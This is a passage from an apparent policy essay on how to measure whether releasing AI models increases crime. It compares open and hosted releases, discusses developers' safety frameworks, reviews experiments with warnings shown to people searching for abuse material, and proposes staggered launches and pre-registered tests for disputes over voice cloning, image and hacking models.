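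The same evidence can justify a hosted release but not an open one. In the example of a release with a 12 per cent chance of harm, publishing the weights has expected benefits of $50 million over five years and expected losses of $60 million, for an expected net loss to society of $10 million. If the company instead hosts the model, and withdraws it if the first year's data reveal harm, the expected net gain is $33 million. The gain is still about $12 million if the data would reveal real harm only half the time (ignoring false alarms).

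That sum favours caution because it counts no extra benefit from openness and assumes that withdrawing the hosted model would stop the harm, which it wouldn't if a rival had published something similar. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so a demand for safety can become impossible to meet. Özcan and colleagues ask for credible evidence rather than certainty, but somebody still has to decide how much added crime counts as safe. The benefits are also poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies examine the economic effect of advanced open models, and they infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

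A third view accepts some harm for the sake of a more valuable benefit. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* is about biological weapons, not ordinary crime, but it states this reasoning unusually frankly. He put the yearly damage from the releases he considered at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubted that ordinary economic benefits could match it. He thought the benefit to research into preventing AI takeover outweighed the damage. Outside researchers can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, and open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. If a benefit of that kind could outweigh an expected 100,000 deaths a year, it could presumably outweigh a modest rise in fraud.

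A commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only the small models and get most of the benefit with less of the risk. Greenblatt agreed the value was uncertain, and wrote that it would fall substantially if companies gave outside researchers better access. The harm also falls on people who get little from the research and never agreed to support it, such as those who lose their savings to fraud or whose classmates make sexual images of them. Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases, and thought a company making one would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial body had made the decision.

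Another commenter on the same post dismissed much of AI safety research as self-serving, saying that the leading AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings in them, conveniently conclude that their free competitors are a deadly threat. The commenter compared this to early internet companies lobbying to make the internet's protocols private. The suspicion has some support outside that thread. SlashNext sold protection against the kind of phishing its 1,265 per cent figure described, and a company that sells access to a hosted model gains if governments restrict models that people can download for free.

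A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and developers of open models have interests too. People who distrust industry forecasts can test them by asking companies, academics and independent forecasters to predict a particular crime figure a year ahead, publishing the predictions, and checking whose were too high. If the companies overshot year after year, governments would have good reason to discount their warnings, but a single bad forecast from a security firm would be weak evidence.

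### What developers have promised

Developers take positions on the burden of proof in their safety frameworks, but for catastrophes rather than everyday crime. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Americans reported a total of $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, far below the framework's dollar threshold.

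The framework uses two baselines. OpenAI decides whether a danger deserves special tracking by asking whether someone could already cause it without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. An outcome counts as new if the tools of 2021 could produce it only on a smaller scale, at greater cost or with more expertise, so a model that only saves attackers time can qualify. OpenAI decides whether it may loosen its safeguards by looking at rivals' current models. The first test resembles the fraud example's $160,000 uplift over no AI, and the second resembles its $38,000 uplift from one release.

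Before loosening its protections in response to a rival's less protected model, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts, announce the change publicly and share information showing that its own protections remain stronger. The change also must not meaningfully increase overall risk. Checking this requires an estimate of uplift, but the clause specifies no method or margin of error, so a company could rely on a weak study that found no uplift.

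Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry accept the burden of proof. Under its policy, a developer whose model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic no longer promises to meet all such standards alone, but it has adopted commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Like OpenAI's clause, which allows less protection when a rival is careless, these commitments make a company's conduct depend on facts about its competitors that outsiders can seldom check.

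In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the company's honesty about promises it might not have kept, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

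### Two experiments on people looking for abuse material

Better evidence is possible, even about people with strong reasons to hide. Google shows a box above the results of searches that appear to seek CSAM. Until February 2025, the box mostly explained how to report such material. Google then replaced it in several countries with one that warned of the consequences and offered confidential help.

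*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people made another such query in the same session, using about 697,000 search sessions in nine of those countries and 372,000 in five countries that had no box before or after. The new message reduced this rate by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The reduction was 5.6 points in an analysis of only the European countries.

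The result is good evidence that wording can change what some people do next. It is weaker evidence of how much abuse material they went on to view. Google's records don't show whether a person gave up or switched to a dark-web browser, and some of the queries came from people following the news. In March, the arrest of a former politician in Denmark caused a burst of such searches in a comparison country that distorted two weeks of the data. The researchers also tried comparing speakers of different languages within the same countries, but abandoned that check because the groups' trends had not been parallel beforehand.

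Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of data from before the change, because Google keeps detailed data of this kind for 90 days. The team did not agree on its comparison countries until 17 April, two months after the launch, when most of the earlier records were gone. If they had chosen the countries in advance, they could have saved about three months of earlier data. They urge other companies to introduce such warnings in a way that allows a randomised trial.

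Some of the same researchers came closer to that on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. The site blocks sexual search terms and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site rotated eight persuasive messages and a neutral one over 70 days. On every tenth day, the site picked the message at random for each warning.

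Those seven random days produced 162,873 warnings. All eight persuasive messages got more clicks on the link than the neutral one, raising the odds of a click by between 12 and 76 per cent. Messages about the harm to children did best. Over the whole campaign the click rate was 15.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent in the 70 days before. The site had also redesigned the page, which probably accounts for a good part of the rise, since even the neutral message had a click rate of 12.2 per cent on the random days. The before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the wording and the redesign, but random assignment let the researchers isolate the effect of the wording.

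Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no detectable change in how often people searched for banned terms. Their 95 per cent interval, which allows for carry-over between days, runs from a 25 per cent fall in the odds of such a search to a 13 per cent rise, so the new warnings may have had no effect on searching or may have deterred a good deal of it. They suggest that earlier measures had already deterred many of the people a warning could reach, since these searches had fallen by 58 per cent between 2017 and 2024.

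Both teams measured illicit behaviour on a large scale without identifying anybody. Studying a new AI capability is ethically harder. A warning is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a release might add victims, and a researcher can't justify that to get a cleaner estimate.

### Releasing a model so that its effects can be measured

A company that has already decided to release a hosted model can avoid most of that objection by staggering the launch. It divides the places it serves into groups, randomly picks one to get the model first, and gives it to the rest six months later. Nobody faces a risk they wouldn't have faced in an ordinary launch, and some people face it later. If the early places see more crime than the late ones during those six months, a bankruptcy or a change in reporting is an unlikely explanation, because it would usually affect both groups.

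Random assignment removes bias, but unrelated changes in crime can still hide an effect. Suppose that crime reports in each region drift by about 20 per cent over six months for unrelated reasons. With 40 regions, half of them given early access, the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 18 per cent or more. With 200 regions, it could detect a rise of 8 per cent. Comparing regions also works badly if offenders in one region attack victims in another, as online fraudsters do.

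Staggering a release by account gives a far larger sample, and a company can do it alone. It can then check, for instance, whether banks later link more of the early accounts than the late ones to fraud. But a fraudster who is still waiting for access may use a rival's model or open another account, and the company would see neither. Account trials are best for learning which features people abuse, while estimating total crime requires comparing places or groups of victims.

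Before the launch, the two sides should register what they will count, for how long, and what result would change their minds. Otherwise each side can later choose whichever outcome suits it. The registered question should be whether the study can rule out an effect large enough to matter. Suppose both sides agree that a 5 per cent rise in fraud would be unacceptable. In the weekly series at the start of this section, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of 3.8 per cent if the weeks were independent, which would rule out a 5 per cent rise. With the carry-over between weeks, the margin is 7.7 per cent, so the same estimate would not rule it out.

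Registration also keeps a company from quietly dropping an unwelcome result, provided an independent body holds the plan and the data. Google published a study of a feature meant to prevent crime, but a company has much less reason to publish a finding that its product caused crime. Google's search logs also remain private, so outsiders can't check its analysis.

Developers who intend to publish a model's weights could first offer it as a hosted service for some months, when they would have usage records and could shut the service down. If crime rises while the safeguards are on, it will probably rise at least as much once users can remove them. If crime does not rise, the safeguards may be the reason, and the developer will have learned little about the open version. The developer would still need to remove the safeguards and compare the model with the best open models people can already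 download.

The records are far more useful when researchers can link them to complaints. Banks and police hold the scam messages and recordings that victims received, and the developer holds a log of what its model produced. An independent body could compare digital fingerprints of the two, discard everything that doesn't match, and publish only totals large enough to conceal individuals. The matches would show which scams used the model, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on victims' guesses about AI. To estimate uplift, researchers would combine the matches with data from the staggered launch. If matched frauds appear in the regions that got the model early, but total fraud rises no faster there than in the regions that got it late, offenders have probably just switched tools.

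Crime reports also need to include the same questions about AI in every region, and those questions need to be more detailed than NCMEC's single checkbox. If the wording changes in only some regions during the trial, the change in how crimes are labelled will look like a change in crime.

Interviews with offenders can provide evidence of what they would have done without the model, which logs and totals don't contain. Researchers could ask people in prison or in treatment which tools they had tried before, what had stopped them, and how long the work used to take, and check the answers against case files. People who have been caught may differ from those who haven't, and some will blame the software to excuse themselves. Anonymous surveys reach a different group. Ahmia's warning page already invites people to fill one in, so a question about AI tools would be easy to add.

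### Three disputes

The first case is a company about to launch a hosted voice-cloning service, which critics expect to increase fraud by people posing as relatives, officials or executives. The company could release languages in random order, because most victims of a scam in Finnish live in Finland. Staggering the release by the customer's country would not work well, because fraudsters can call from anywhere. With 24 languages, and losses in each drifting independently by about 15 per cent, the study could reliably detect a 17 per cent rise in impersonation losses. It should also count losses that nobody has labelled as involving AI.

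An estimate near zero, with a margin of error of about 12 per cent, would rule out a predicted rise in losses of a fifth but not one of 5 per cent. Critics who predict the smaller rise should say before the study starts that such a result wouldn't change their minds. The service's defenders should change theirs if losses rise clearly faster in the early languages and the service's own audio turns up in the additional cases. If losses rise but the recordings don't match the service's audio, publicity about voice cloning may have led more people to report fraud. This dispute is the easiest of the three to settle because the company can pause the launch at six months, though some frauds will be reported after that.

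A dispute over an open-weight image model that can make sexual images of real people is harder to settle, because other open models that can make them are already in circulation. Before release, independent testers could compare the new model with those, using lawful stand-ins for the abusive material, on how realistic the results are, how often a novice succeeds, and whether the model runs on cheaper machines. If the new model is no better on any of these, critics should accept that its release adds little, even if they rightly object to the whole class of models. If novices succeed much more often with it, its defenders can no longer argue that offenders already have everything they need.

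That comparison can't show how many more people would be harmed. To count victims who never report, the developer could launch a hosted version in some areas before others and run anonymous surveys in schools. A clear rise in victims in the early areas should persuade the developer to keep the weights private. If the surveys find no such rise, that should persuade critics only about the hosted version. After an open release, researchers can still learn whether the new model adds victims or replaces older software. If its share of the images on abuse forums grows while the number of different people in them follows its earlier trend, replacement is the more likely explanation. That finding would come too late to affect this release, though it could inform the next one.

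For an open-weight model with advanced hacking abilities, no study of actual crime could be finished in time to settle a dispute over its release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Suppose a developer wanted to publish the weights of a similar model. Criminals have reacted to published attack code within weeks, and the worst attacks are too rare for an increase to show up quickly. If a country normally suffers four very large attacks a year and the release doubles that to eight, a one-year study would detect the change only about 41 per cent of the time, and the weights would be public throughout. Withholding the weights for a year while collecting data from hosted use may not help much either, because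 open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

The two sides could still agree on tests that take weeks. Independent testers would remove the new model's safeguards, then use it and the best available open models to attack defended networks. If the open models do about as well at a similar cost, people who want to block the release should concede that its marginal risk is low. If the new model breaks into systems that the open models can't, people who want to publish it should stop saying that attackers gain nothing.

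Researchers can also measure defenders' progress. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which organisations can use advanced AI to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities. OpenAI sells access to such models, so some readers will distrust its forecast, but the idea suggests a test that doesn't depend on trusting the company. After defenders have had hosted access for several months, researchers could take a random sample of the serious flaws the model has found and count how many remain open on systems in use. If defenders have repaired nearly all of them, the argument for waiting is much weaker. If most are still open in hospitals and small firms that rarely update their software, the developer would be knowingly releasing a tool that attackers could use against exposed targets, and a lack of recorded attacks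 before the release would not justify it.
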